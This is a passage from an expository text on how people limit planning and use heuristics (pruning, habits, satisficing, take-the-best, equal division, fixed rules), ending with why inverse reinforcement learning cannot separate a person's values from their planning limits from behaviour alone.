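How far ahead a person plans may also vary by chance. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) modelled people as having some probability of stopping after each step and counting the rest as zero. If that probability is 0.2, they take account of the second step 80 per cent of the time and the third 64 per cent of the time. On average, an outcome k steps beyond the first gets a weight of 0.8^k. This is the formula for exponential discounting, even though the person cares about every outcome equally. But the weight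 depends on the number of steps they have to think through rather than the length of the wait.

### Stopping at a large loss

People may also stop thinking through a sequence of choices when it reaches a large loss. Huys and colleagues tested for this behavior, which they call pruning because it is like cutting branches from a tree of possible choices. Pruning saves effort, but it keeps people from seeing any gain that comes after the loss.

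Forty-six people learned to move between six boxes on a screen using two keys. Each move led to a fixed box and gained or lost a fixed sum. Most moves gained or lost 20 pence, one gained 140, and a few caused a large loss. The players had to find the best sequence of two to eight moves from a random starting box. The large loss was 140 pence for one group, 100 for another and 70 for a third. When it was 140, at least one of the best sequences always avoided it, so pruning didn't lose the players any money. When it was 70, the best sequence often went through the loss to reach the gain of 140, so pruning was expensive.

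A model in which people worked out every sequence to the end predicted 77 per cent of their choices, while the best-fitting model predicted 91 per cent. In the best-fitting model, people sometimes stopped planning at random, stopped more often after a large loss, and were drawn to boxes that had paid well in the past. According to this model, 40 of the 46 people were more likely to stop after a large loss than after other moves. Huys and colleagues found no sign that people did this less when it cost them more, and concluded that this pruning is a reflex. But each group had only about 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate adjustment.

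People in the 70-pence group often accepted a large loss at the start of a three-move sequence to reach the gain that followed. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence, they tended to miss the gain. Huys and colleagues reproduced this pattern without assuming that people prune more in longer problems, because a fixed chance of stopping at each step adds up over more steps.

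Loss aversion could also explain why people avoid paths with large losses. Someone who considers both payments would prefer B to A only if losses counted more than 2.4 times as much as gains. But a large enough second payment would persuade a loss-averse person to choose A, whereas it would have no effect on someone who didn't look past the first payment. The table shows the effect of raising A's second payment from 140 to 1,000.

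| Person | A, if it ends in 140 | A, if it ends in 1,000 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers both payments equally | 70 | 930 | 0 |
| Counts losses 2.5 times | −35 | 825 | −30 |
| Discounts the second payment by half | 0 | 430 | 10 |
| Looks one step ahead | −70 | −70 | 20 |
| Stops after a loss of 70 or more | −70 | −70 | 0 |

The last four people all choose B at first. After the rise, those who dislike losses or discount the future switch to A, and those who don't look past the first payment stay with B.

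Huys and colleagues fitted models to test whether loss aversion or pruning better explained the players' choices. They estimated that players weighed large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains. Loss aversion alone fitted the choices poorly, and pruning still improved the fit after they allowed for loss aversion. Adding loss aversion to the best model did not improve the fit. Among the players, none of whom had a psychiatric illness, those with more symptoms of low mood pruned more after large losses. Huys and colleagues had predicted this, but they had also predicted a link with neuroticism and did not find one.

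Although this reflex was a mistake in the 70-pence game, it may still be a good use of limited computation outside the laboratory. If large losses in ordinary life seldom lead to gains that make up for them, a person who stops planning at a large loss saves effort and misses little.

### Stored values and habits

People made a different mistake because they were drawn to boxes that had paid well. From one box, they could lose 20 pence by moving to a second box, from which they could then gain 140. With at least two moves left, this was the right choice, and they made it 90 per cent of the time. With only one move left, they could no longer reach the 140 and should have moved to the other box to gain 20, but about 40 per cent of the time they still moved to the one that usually paid off.

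These players seem to have relied partly on a stored value, an average of the rewards that have followed an action or position in the past. A simple rule keeps it up to date:

new stored value = old stored value + α × (reward received − old stored value),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the person learns. Looking up a stored value takes almost no effort. Researchers in this field call behaviour habitual if it depends on stored values alone, without any working out of what will follow.

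Stored values can be out of date. Suppose the second payment on path A was 40 for years and has just risen to 140. A man who looks one step ahead and uses stored values for the rest still values A at −70 + 40 = −30 and B at 20 − 20 = 0, so he takes B. If his learning rate α is 0.2, trying A twice would raise the stored value to 76 and change his mind, but his current estimates give him no reason to try it. Even if he has heard about the rise, it won't affect his choice unless he plans as far ahead as the second payment.

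Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that planning and habit compete, and that the more reliable one controls behaviour. Planning can go wrong when it involves many steps, while the stored values behind habit improve with experience, so habit should eventually take over in a familiar task. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, also considered the time that planning takes. They argued that a person should plan only when the extra accuracy is worth the delay, which applies the value of computation to the choice between planning and habit.

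People can also combine habit with planning. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) suggested in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* that people work out the first k rewards and add the stored value of the position they would then reach. This is pure habit when k = 0 and pure planning when k covers all the remaining steps.

They tested this on 30 people in a game with three stages. At each of the first two stages, players chose one of two pictures. The chosen picture took them to one place 70 per cent of the time and to another 30 per cent of the time. One of four final places held a reward, which stayed there for about five rounds and then moved. Half the players had two seconds for each choice and half had 0.7 seconds.

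A player's first choice in the next round shows how far ahead they planned. Suppose a player reaches the reward through a likely first move and an unlikely second one. If they plan all the way, they know that the winning place is easier to reach from the other side of the game, so they change their first choice. If they plan one step and then use stored values, they register only that the middle place led to a reward, so they repeat their first choice to get back there.

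Both groups mixed full planning with one-step planning that used stored values. In the fitted models, the group with less time relied more on one-step planning (p < 0.01). A simpler comparison of how often players repeated their choices showed the same difference after rewarded rounds (p = 0.034) but no difference in one-step planning after unrewarded ones (p = 0.9). At the second stage, where only one step remained to plan, the weight on habit was 0.37 in the group with more time and 0.59 in the group with less. The evidence that time pressure reduces planning depth is reasonable but not strong, because each group had only 15 people and nobody played at both speeds.

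There is better evidence that people did not simply ignore what came after the first step. The first stage never paid anything, so a player who looked one step ahead and counted the rest as zero would have been indifferent between the two pictures, but the players were not indifferent.

### Leaving things out of the picture

Looking fewer steps ahead is one way to simplify a plan. Another is to simplify the situation. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people first decide which details to think about and then plan as if nothing else existed. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, write the value of a simplified picture C as

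value of the picture = value of acting on the plan it leads to − number of objects in C.

The first term is the plan's value in the real world, including the effects of anything the person ignored. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to overtake a car while another is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the roadside. Suppose that overtaking safely is worth 10, a crash is worth −100, and each car the driver thinks about subtracts 1. A driver who ignores the car in the passing lane has a 30 per cent chance of hitting it, so thinking only about the car ahead is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 − 1 = −24. Thinking about both moving cars is worth 10 − 2 = 8, and thinking about all three is worth 10 − 3 = 7. The driver should therefore ignore the parked car, even if they care a great deal about not hitting it.

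Simplifying a problem should leave the decision unchanged, but if it leaves out something important, the person acts as if they did not care about it. Banerjee and colleagues add learned habits of attention to the model. A driver from southern California may tend not to consider ice, while one from North Dakota does. In their simulations, a driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice crosses two icy patches and risks skidding into parked cars. An observer might think this driver is reckless, although the driver wants to avoid a crash as much as anyone.

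The theory is partly circular, because a person seems to need a full plan to know which details they can safely omit. They could make a rough guess from experience, as the North Dakota driver does, but that guess will be least reliable in unfamiliar situations. The formula also depends on a good measure of effort, and counting objects ignores that some are much harder to think about than others.

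### Do people choose a sensible depth?

Planning is hard to study because it leaves few traces. One solution is to hide the rewards and make people click to see them, so that each click stands for a step of thought. In one such game, 95 people chose three-move routes through a web of locations, each worth −10, −5, 5 or 10. Each click revealed the value of one location and took three seconds. The researchers also calculated the best policy for deciding what to reveal and when to stop, given the time each click took.

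People came fairly close to the best policy, earning 0.92 points a round less than it would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking. They investigated whichever route looked best so far on 81.5 per cent of clicks, compared with 51.7 per cent for random clicking. Abandoning a route after a large loss is usually right in this game, so pruning can be part of a good policy. Like the best policy, people tended to stop clicking once one route was well ahead of the others. But the size of the lead affected them much less than it should have. Its weight in a statistical model of stopping was 1.68 for people and 4.64 for the best policy.

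A second experiment, with 298 people, changed where the large rewards and losses could occur. When these came at the start of each route, people compared the first points of several routes, but when they came at the end, people followed a route to its last point, past small losses on the way. In a third experiment, 291 people could reveal points in any order, and those who knew the largest values were at the end usually looked there first. People therefore adjusted the direction of their planning as well as its depth.

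When large values were equally likely anywhere, people were also biased towards working forwards from the start. On 92.4 per cent of clicks, they revealed a point only after revealing one that led to it, compared with 75.5 per cent for the best policy. This bias hurt their performance in the game only slightly. In a fourth experiment, 93 people planned road trips by looking up hotel prices. They again mostly worked forwards, but broke the pattern more often when doing so was more useful.

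These games made planning easier than it normally is. The screen kept showing every value that people had revealed, and they got practice and immediate feedback. Someone planning a career has to remember what they have already considered, and may wait years to find out whether they looked far enough ahead.

In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) asked people to draw a path on a phone through a grid they could see in full without clicking. The path had to collect every gem without crossing the same point twice, and people had 60 seconds for each of 90 problems. In some problems they could succeed by always going to the nearest gem. In others this led to a dead end, and they had to plan for up to eight gems at once. The analysis covered the 65 of 160 participants who tried at least 80 problems.

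The researchers compared the number of gems people collected before first turning back with the number collected by eight computer planners, with planning depths from one to eight. In every group of problems, the planner that most often matched people best was the shallowest one that could solve the problems. A model in which people adjusted their depth to each problem also did better than any model with a fixed depth.

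This result fits the idea that people plan no further than they need to, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, a planner of depth four always fails a problem of depth five, so it cannot resemble someone who solves that problem without turning back. Part of the result therefore shows only that people often solved the problems. Second, when Eluchans and colleagues allowed the planners to make random moves, which improved the fit, they could no longer distinguish adjustable depth from a fixed depth of eight. The planners needed more randomness to match people on deeper problems (a correlation of 0.6), so people's choices were also less reliable when they had to plan further ahead.

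Eluchans and colleagues do not know how people would recognise the right planning depth before finding a solution. People may judge it from a quick look at the grid, or start with a shallow plan and extend it until it works. They also preferred points with many well-connected neighbours to points on the shortest path. This makes a route longer but keeps other routes open, which is useful to someone who has not planned the whole way.

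Planning depth may also change from moment to moment within a task. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people playing a road-crossing game. A model that let depth vary with the situation correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of actions, compared with 54.9 per cent for a standard model that assumes unlimited foresight. Some of the gain may come from the first model being more flexible, because it mixes several planners.

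### What practice does to depth

Planning may become shallower with practice. If stored values grow more accurate with experience, a person gains less by working out further steps. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, a theoretical paper, derives this result and predicts a gradual shift from planning to habit, whereas earlier models predicted a sudden one.

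In board games, however, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues reported in 2023 that players plan further ahead as they become more expert. Eluchans and colleagues describe similar findings across games, with depth levelling off at about the range that classic studies found in top chess players. Those players looked an average of 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead, and at most 6.8 to 9.1, although another study put the average for grandmasters at 13.8. The gap suggests that estimates of depth depend heavily on how researchers measure it.

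The two findings may be compatible because practice improves both stored values and the ability to plan. A commuter meets the same junctions every day, so stored values soon become accurate and planning adds little. A chess player keeps meeting new positions, for which no stored value is exact, and practice makes it easier to plan ahead from them. If this is right, a commuter who ignores a new, faster road may want a short journey as much as before but plan less because of experience.

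## Rules people use when outcomes cannot be predicted

A commuter can find an overlooked faster road by planning the route again with a new map, but more planning helps much less when nobody knows how likely the possible outcomes are. Someone deciding whether to emigrate can't list everything that might happen or work out the odds from records of similar people's moves. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations with known probabilities, such as roulette, and "uncertainty" for situations without them.

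When people cannot predict outcomes, they often rely on rules that require few forecasts. They could always make up probabilities instead. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had a probability for everything that could happen, but he also thought that nobody could plan even a picnic by weighing every possible outcome. Consistent probabilities can also be badly wrong. Although more thought usually helps a chess player, an emigrant who calculates ten years ahead from a guess about the job market only learns what the guess implies.

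### Why ignoring information can improve a forecast

The usual defence of simple rules is that they save effort in return for some loss of accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that simple rules can also be more accurate than methods that use all the information, even when information and calculation are free. To explain how, they divide the average squared error of a forecast into three parts:

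total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far a person's forecasts would be off on average, across all the samples of experience they might have had. Variance is how much their forecasts would change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict.

Suppose a woman wants to predict how much she will enjoy a seaside holiday, to decide what to pay for it. On average she enjoys seaside holidays at 7 points and mountain holidays at 6, though she doesn't know this, and individual holidays vary around their average with a standard deviation of 3. She has had two of each. If she averages only the seaside holidays, her estimate has no bias and a variance of 9/2 = 4.5. If she averages all four, her estimate centres on 6.5, which gives a squared bias of 0.25, but the variance falls to 9/4 = 2.25. Her expected squared error, leaving out the random variation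 in the next holiday, is then 2.5 instead of 4.5. She predicts better by ignoring where she went, even though this information was relevant and took no effort to obtain.

The advantage shrinks as she gains experience. After n holidays of each kind, the error is 9/n if she keeps the kinds apart and 0.25 + 9/(2n) if she groups them together, so keeping them apart is better after more than 18 of each. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that variance also matters more when experience is noisy or when new situations differ from past ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. When they fitted curves to random samples of 30 days, more flexible curves always fitted those days better, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the other days.

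### Taking the first option that is good enough

Satisficing, the rule Simon expected house sellers to follow, can work without probabilities. It requires only an aspiration level, the lowest value a person will accept. Suppose a seller turns down four offers and sets the level at the best of them. If all the offers come independently from the same market, the best of four is on average better than 80 per cent of offers in that market. The first later offer to beat it is on average better than 90 per cent. These figures hold for any such market, so the seller does not need to know how offers vary. But there is an even chance that none of the next four offers will beat the level, so a seller in a hurry has to lower it over time. If the market is falling, the level will be too high from the start.

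Satisficing makes choices depend on the order of the options. If offers of £300,000 and £310,000 both meet the seller's minimum price, the seller takes whichever comes first, and someone who observed both orders would see a preference reversal.

Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin tested satisficing in 2011 by asking people to choose among amounts of money written as arithmetic problems. They recorded each person's preferred option over time as well as the final choice. Most people worked through the options in sequence and stopped when they found a large enough amount. This is good evidence that people satisfice when evaluating options takes effort. It doesn't show what they do when the odds are unknown, because anyone could have found the best option by doing more arithmetic.

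### One good reason, or a simple count

Two other rules compare options by their features, which researchers call cues. In take-the-best, a person

1. considers the cues in order of validity, which is how often each cue has pointed to the better option in past cases where the options differed on it;
2. stops at the first cue on which the present options differ; and
3. chooses the option that this cue favours.

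Someone guessing which of two cities is larger might first consider whether each has a team in the top football league and, if only one does, choose that city without considering anything else. In tallying, a person counts how many cues favour each option and chooses the one with more, giving every cue the same weight.

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared these rules with multiple regression, which estimates a weight for each cue that takes account of all the others. They used 20 real data sets on questions such as which of two Chicago schools had the higher dropout rate, and tested each method on cases it had not learned from.

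| Method | Cues used per decision | Correct on the cases used for learning | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |

Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked experienced decision theorists to predict the result, the theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression. At moderate sample sizes, take-the-best also predicted city sizes better than a standard neural network. It lost this advantage when the researchers ordered the cues by a more elaborate method that accounted for overlap between them, because ignoring the overlap had kept the variance low.

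Later tests suggest that the rules are nearly as accurate as regression, but not more accurate. Şimşek and Buckmann compared the methods on 63 data sets in *Learning From Small Samples*. When the methods learned from half the objects in each set, logistic regression was right 74.7 per cent of the time, take-the-best 74.3, using the single best cue for every decision 73.4, and tallying 72.5. Tallying generally did best when there were very few examples to learn from. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) tested simple rules against stronger methods, including random forests, on 56 data sets. On average, the rules were a few percentage points less accurate than the best method.

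The original comparison also put regression at a disadvantage. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), note that the original researchers had reduced measurements such as living space to "above the median" or "below the median", which discarded detail that regression could have used. On house prices, take-the-best beat regression after 20 training comparisons but lost to it after 100. When Parpart and colleagues specified each cue's direction in advance, regression outperformed tallying. A large part of tallying's success may therefore come from regression getting some cue directions wrong in small samples. People often know these directions from common sense, such as that more bedrooms raise a house's price.

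All these questions have right answers. When people use the same rules to decide what they want, their choices can look strange. Consider three flats, ranked from best (1) to worst (3) on each feature:

| | Rent | Light | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Flat B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Flat C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Someone who counts features prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that makes a money pump possible. Someone who uses take-the-best and considers rent first will choose a dark flat over a bright one that costs £5 more a month. No amount of extra light would change this, so an observer might conclude that this person cares about almost nothing but rent.

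### Equal shares

An investor who divides money equally among the available options needs no forecasts. The standard alternative, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, is to estimate the average return of each option and how the returns move together, and work out the best balance of return and risk. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, in *Optimal versus naive diversification* (2009), tested 14 models of this general kind on seven sets of data. None consistently earned a better return relative to risk, or required less trading, than equal division. Their calculations suggest that the Markowitz method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

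Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023. Again no strategy won consistently, but strategies from the original study significantly beat equal division on return relative to risk in 19 of 72 comparisons, up from 5. At a significance level of 10 per cent, about seven would do so by chance. Gelmini and Uberti suggest that more volatile markets favoured the optimising strategies. The strategies also improved when they used all past data instead of only the latest ten years, as expected from the bias-variance argument.

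With equal division, however, the result depends on how somebody else has grouped the options. A saver who divides money equally among funds will put 80 per cent into shares if offered four share funds and one bond fund, but only 20 per cent if offered one share fund and four bond funds. In 2001, Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler reported that pension savers put 75 per cent of their money into shares in a plan with five share funds and one fixed-income fund, but only 34 per cent in a plan with one share fund and four fixed-income funds. One plan was for airline pilots and the other for university staff, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In 2006, Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang examined records of more than half a million savers and found that they typically chose three or four funds and tended to divide their money evenly among those. The proportion of share funds on offer had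 little effect on how much they put into shares.

### Variety for an unknown future self

People also choose more variety when they are unsure what they will want later. In a 1990 study, Itamar Simonson had students choose snacks for three weekly classes. Of those who chose all three snacks at the first class, 64 per cent picked three different ones, compared with 9 per cent of those who chose each week. Simonson proposed that people who choose in advance are uncertain about their future tastes, and that choosing a variety is an easy way to deal with this.

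Choosing a variety of options protects people from misjudging a lasting taste, but not from random changes in taste. Suppose a student orders three snacks in advance, one for each week. She thinks her favourite will be crisps with probability 0.6 and chocolate with probability 0.4, and getting her favourite is worth 1 and the other snack 0. Three packets of crisps are worth 1.8 on average, while two packets and a chocolate bar are worth 1.6. If her favourite is the same every week, ordering only crisps leaves a 40 per cent chance that she never gets it, while the mixture guarantees that she gets it at least once. If her favourite changes at random from week to week, the chance that she never gets it is 6.4 per cent with only crisps and 9.6 per cent with the mixture.

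Most students already know which snacks they like, so this kind of protection can't justify much of the variety they chose. In 1995, Daniel Read and George Loewenstein found further evidence of a mistake when they offered children two kinds of chocolate bar at Halloween. All the children who chose two bars at one house took one of each, but only 48 per cent of those who chose one bar at each of two neighbouring houses did. Both groups put the bars in a bag to eat later, so they were equally uncertain about what they would want. Read and Loewenstein suggest that people treat choices made together as a set. They also suggest that people imagine the times they will eat the snacks as closer together than they are, and so overestimate how tired of the same snack they will be.

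### Keeping options open

A person who can postpone a choice need not predict their tastes. In 1979 the economist David Kreps worked out what it means to value a menu, a set of options from which one will choose later. In his representation, the value of menu A is

V(A) = Σ U(best option in A for state s, s), summed over every state s of the person's future tastes,

where U includes how likely the state is. Suppose a man booking a restaurant will want steak with probability 0.6 and fish with probability 0.4. The dish he wants is worth 10 to him and the other is worth 4. A steak restaurant is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, a fish restaurant 6.4, and one that serves both 10. He prefers steak to fish, but he would give up as much as 2.4 to have both on the menu. If he then orders steak, an observer may think he has paid for nothing.

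Kreps proved that a person's ranking of menus fits this formula under two main conditions. First, the person never prefers a menu to a larger one that includes all its options. This rules out people who want to remove temptations. Second, if adding some options to a menu gains the person nothing, adding the same options to a larger version of that menu gains them nothing either. But the man's choices between menus do not show how likely he thinks he is to want fish. If that probability were 0.2 instead of 0.4, every menu would still have the same value if the meal mattered twice as much to him when he wanted fish and three quarters as much when he wanted steak.

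People sometimes give up too much to keep their options open. Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely reported in 2004 that players of a computer game used moves to keep unprofitable options from disappearing, and earned less as a result. The players did this even though it gave them little information, so uncertainty about the future is a poor explanation for their behavior. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert found in 2002 that people liked a photograph less when they could still exchange it for another, although they hadn't expected the option to affect how much they liked it.

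### Keeping to a rule

Many people follow fixed rules for certain decisions instead of judging each case, such as never lending money to relatives or always keeping promises. Unlike a habit, which depends on past rewards, such a rule can apply to a situation that a person has never met. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that nobody should break a moral rule that is generally useful and generally practised. He accepted that breaking it would sometimes be better, but thought that nobody could know when.

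In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), the economist Ronald Heiner gave a condition for when exceptions are worthwhile. Suppose that breaking a rule would gain g in a share π of cases and lose l in the others. A person who judges each case recognises a share r of the good exceptions, but also wrongly breaks the rule in a share w of the other cases. Judging case by case is better than always following the rule only if

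r / w > (l / g) × (1 − π) / π.

Suppose breaking a promise is the better choice one time in ten, and that it gains a woman 10 in those cases and loses her 10 in the rest. Making exceptions is then better than keeping every promise only if she is more than 9 times as likely to break a promise when she should as when she shouldn't. If she breaks 80 per cent of the promises she should break and 20 per cent of the others, that ratio is 4. She would gain 0.8 and lose 1.8 per promise on average, so she should make no exceptions. If she wrongly broke only 5 per cent, the ratio would be 16 and judging case by case would gain her a net 0.35 per promise.

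Experts are often no better than a fixed formula at judging individual cases. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* describes a review by William Grove and colleagues of 136 studies in medicine and psychiatry that compared the two. The formula did better in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and they tied in 65. Many formulas in this line of research just counted the factors for and against. But researchers can check a medical formula against what happened to patients, whereas people rarely find out what would have happened if they had broken a promise.

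Fixed rules also lead people to make choices that look inconsistent. The woman may give up £50 to keep a promise to a man she wouldn't otherwise give £5, so she seems to value his welfare differently in the two cases.

### Borrowing other people's experience

People can use someone else's experience in place of a forecast if their tastes are similar enough. In 2009 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a man. The women predicted more accurately when they knew how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him than when they had his photograph and profile, although most believed the profile would be more useful. For questions of fact, averaging two people's estimates halves the variance if their errors are independent and equally large. In experiments, people usually give their own opinion more weight than the other person's.

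Copying other people stops being informative when they are also copying. Suppose diners choose in turn between two restaurants, and each has a private hint about which is better that is right 70 per cent of the time. If the first two diners choose the same restaurant, the third should follow them even if her own hint favours the other one, and so should everyone after her. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described such cascades in 1992. A hundred diners in one restaurant may then reveal no more about its quality than the first two did, and all of them could end up in the worse restaurant if the first two hints were wrong.

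### Errors, adaptations or approximations?

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman described the rules of thumb behind people's judgements as usually effective but prone to predictable errors. Gigerenzer and Brighton object that almost every experiment in this tradition set out to show people breaking a law of logic or probability. They argue that how good a rule is depends on the environment, a view they call ecological rationality, and that researchers should work out which environments each rule suits.

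Parpart and colleagues offer a different explanation of why simple rules succeed. They proved that tallying and take-the-best give the same answers as Bayesian inference from infinitely strong prior beliefs, which no amount of data could change. For tallying, the belief is that all cues matter equally. If the belief is weaker, the method learns partly from the data, and with no prior belief it becomes a form of regression. In all 20 of the classic data sets, the method predicted better with a belief of intermediate strength than the simple rule did. They conclude that people would do better if they gave doubtful information less weight instead of ignoring it.

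The holiday example illustrates Parpart and colleagues' conclusion and its limits. After 18 holidays of each kind, the woman forecasts seaside holidays best by giving them a weight of 0.75 and mountain holidays 0.25. Her error is then 0.375, compared with 0.5 for either simpler method. After only two of each, the best weights reduce it from 2.5 to 2.475. To find these weights, she would have to know how much the two kinds of holiday really differ, which is what she is trying to learn. Similarly, Parpart and colleagues found the best strengths by measuring accuracy on the test cases, which a person can't do before deciding. Their result refutes the claim that ignoring information is the best possible policy, but a person who can't find the right weights may still do well to ignore information.

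Researchers who favour resource-rational analysis would treat the rules as approximations that save effort. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, derive take-the-best as probabilistic inference by someone with limited mental resources. Defenders of ecological rationality reject this kind of account. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) summarises their objections that Bayesian versions cover only a few basic rules and do not explain how people actually reach decisions. Parpart and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, saying that people might use the simple rules because better methods are too hard to compute, or might use a better method that produces similar choices.

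An experiment could separate the three views by changing the effort required and the amount of data independently.

| If the rule is | When weighing everything becomes effortless but data stay scarce | When data become plentiful but weighing stays hard |
|---|---|---|
| an error | people keep using it | people keep using it |
| an adaptation to scarce data | people keep using it | people start weighing the cues |
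| an approximation that saves effort | people start weighing the cues | people switch only if the gain is worth the effort |

Experiments give some support to the last row. Arndt Bröder found in 2000 that more people used take-the-best when they had to pay for information. But Ben Newell and colleagues reported in 2003 that many people bought more information than take-the-best requires. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto showed in 2006 that people who received feedback moved towards whichever strategy earned more in their environment. This result counts against treating the rules as fixed errors, but both of the other views predict it.

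Whether uncertainty justifies a rule probably depends on the rule. Investors who can't predict the returns on a set of assets have a good reason to divide their money equally among them. But uncertainty isn't a reason to hold more shares just because a pension plan lists more share funds, or for trick-or-treaters to choose two different chocolate bars at one house but two of the same kind when they take one from each of two houses.

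### Why did she keep her promise?

An observer who watches only what people do can't tell whether they follow a rule because they can't forecast or because they value following it. In Heiner's example, the woman with a ratio of 4 keeps every promise because she can't tell which ones to break. Another woman might recognise every exception but still keep every promise, because she values keeping her word at more than 10, the most she could gain by breaking it. An observer who assumed that both women forecast perfectly would conclude that both value promise-keeping at 10 or more, although the first may not value it at all.

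An adviser who could forecast well would need to know how the two women differ. If the adviser knew that breaking a particular promise would do more good than harm, the first woman might be glad to hear it, while the second would still want to keep her word. The other rules raise the same problem, and an observer would have to change what the person knows or can foresee to tell the two cases apart.

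| Behaviour | A value that would also explain it | Change that should stop it if poor foresight is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money equally among charities | Fairness | Good evidence that one charity does more good |
| Choosing varied snacks in advance | Enjoying variety | Choosing each snack on the day |
| Paying to keep options open | Freedom to choose | Learning early what one will want |
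| Copying other people | Fitting in | Reliable information of one's own |

For promises, even this test can fail. A woman who keeps her promises because she distrusts her own judgement may also distrust her judgement that this case is a clear exception, or that the adviser is reliable, and so keep her promise for the same reason as before. She may also fear that one exception will make the next one easier. And after years of keeping promises because she couldn't predict the consequences, she may have come to value keeping them for its own sake. Better forecasts alone would also not settle the separate question of whether to honour a rule that its holder would drop on reflection.

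## Why choices alone do not separate values from limits

Any choice can have more than one explanation, as the two women's promise-keeping did, because behaviour has two causes that an observer cannot see. One is the person's reward function, which records how much they value each outcome. The other is their planner, the procedure that turns their values and beliefs into choices, including its limits and errors. Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning for inferring reward functions from behaviour, therefore have to assume something about the planner before they can conclude anything about values.

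### A perfect record of behaviour

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano argued that more data and faster computers would not remove this problem. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do in every possible situation. This observer can predict everything the person does. But to help the person do better than they would alone, the observer also has to know which of their actions are mistakes, and that requires a model of human error. Testing predictions will not identify the right model of error, because a perfect prediction of someone's behaviour includes their mistakes.

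An example from the discussion of Christiano's post shows how much depends on this model. A woman can choose whether to shoot herself in the foot, and declines. Someone then asks her whether a very distant digit of pi is even, and will shoot her in the foot if she is wrong. She gets it wrong. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that she wants to keep her foot or lose it, and assumes that she slips and does the opposite of what she intends 1 per cent of the time.

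| What the observer assumes | "Wants the foot" at the start | After she declines to shoot | After the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can calculate any digit | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| She cannot calculate this digit | 50% | 99% | 99% |

If she could calculate any digit, someone who wanted to lose her foot would be 99 times more likely to answer wrongly, so a wrong answer would exactly cancel the evidence from her first choice. If she could only guess, she would be wrong half the time whatever she wanted, so a wrong answer would not be evidence of what she wants. After a second wrong answer, the observer who assumes she can calculate any digit would be 99 per cent sure that she wants to be shot.

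The observer can learn about her values and her limits together, without knowing her limits in advance. Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she can calculate the digit. After seeing both choices, the observer is still 98.8 per cent sure that she wants to keep her foot, and now thinks there is only a 0.4 per cent chance that she could have calculated the digit.

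But this worked only because the observer considered only people who try to get what they want. Another woman might want to lose her foot but always pick whatever she expects to frustrate that wish. She would make the same choices as the first woman, declining to shoot 99 per cent of the time and guessing the digit. If the observer starts out thinking the two women are equally likely, no number of such choices will change that.

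### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) turned this into a general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A policy, π, is a complete rule for what a person does in each situation. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so a pair (p, R) explains the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. They proved that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives.

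Such a planner seems contrived, and scientists normally reject such explanations in favor of simpler ones. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore asked whether choosing the simplest pair would identify the sensible one. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. The table applies their main alternatives to the woman in the example.

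| Account | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To keep her foot | Tries to keep it, but can't calculate the digit |
| Indifferent | Nothing at all | Follows a fixed programme |
| Flawless | To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Reversed | To lose her foot | Tries to get the opposite of what she wants |

The proof that the indifferent and flawless accounts are about as simple as any goes as follows:

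1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour.
2. Apply p to R, which gives π. The instruction to do this is short.
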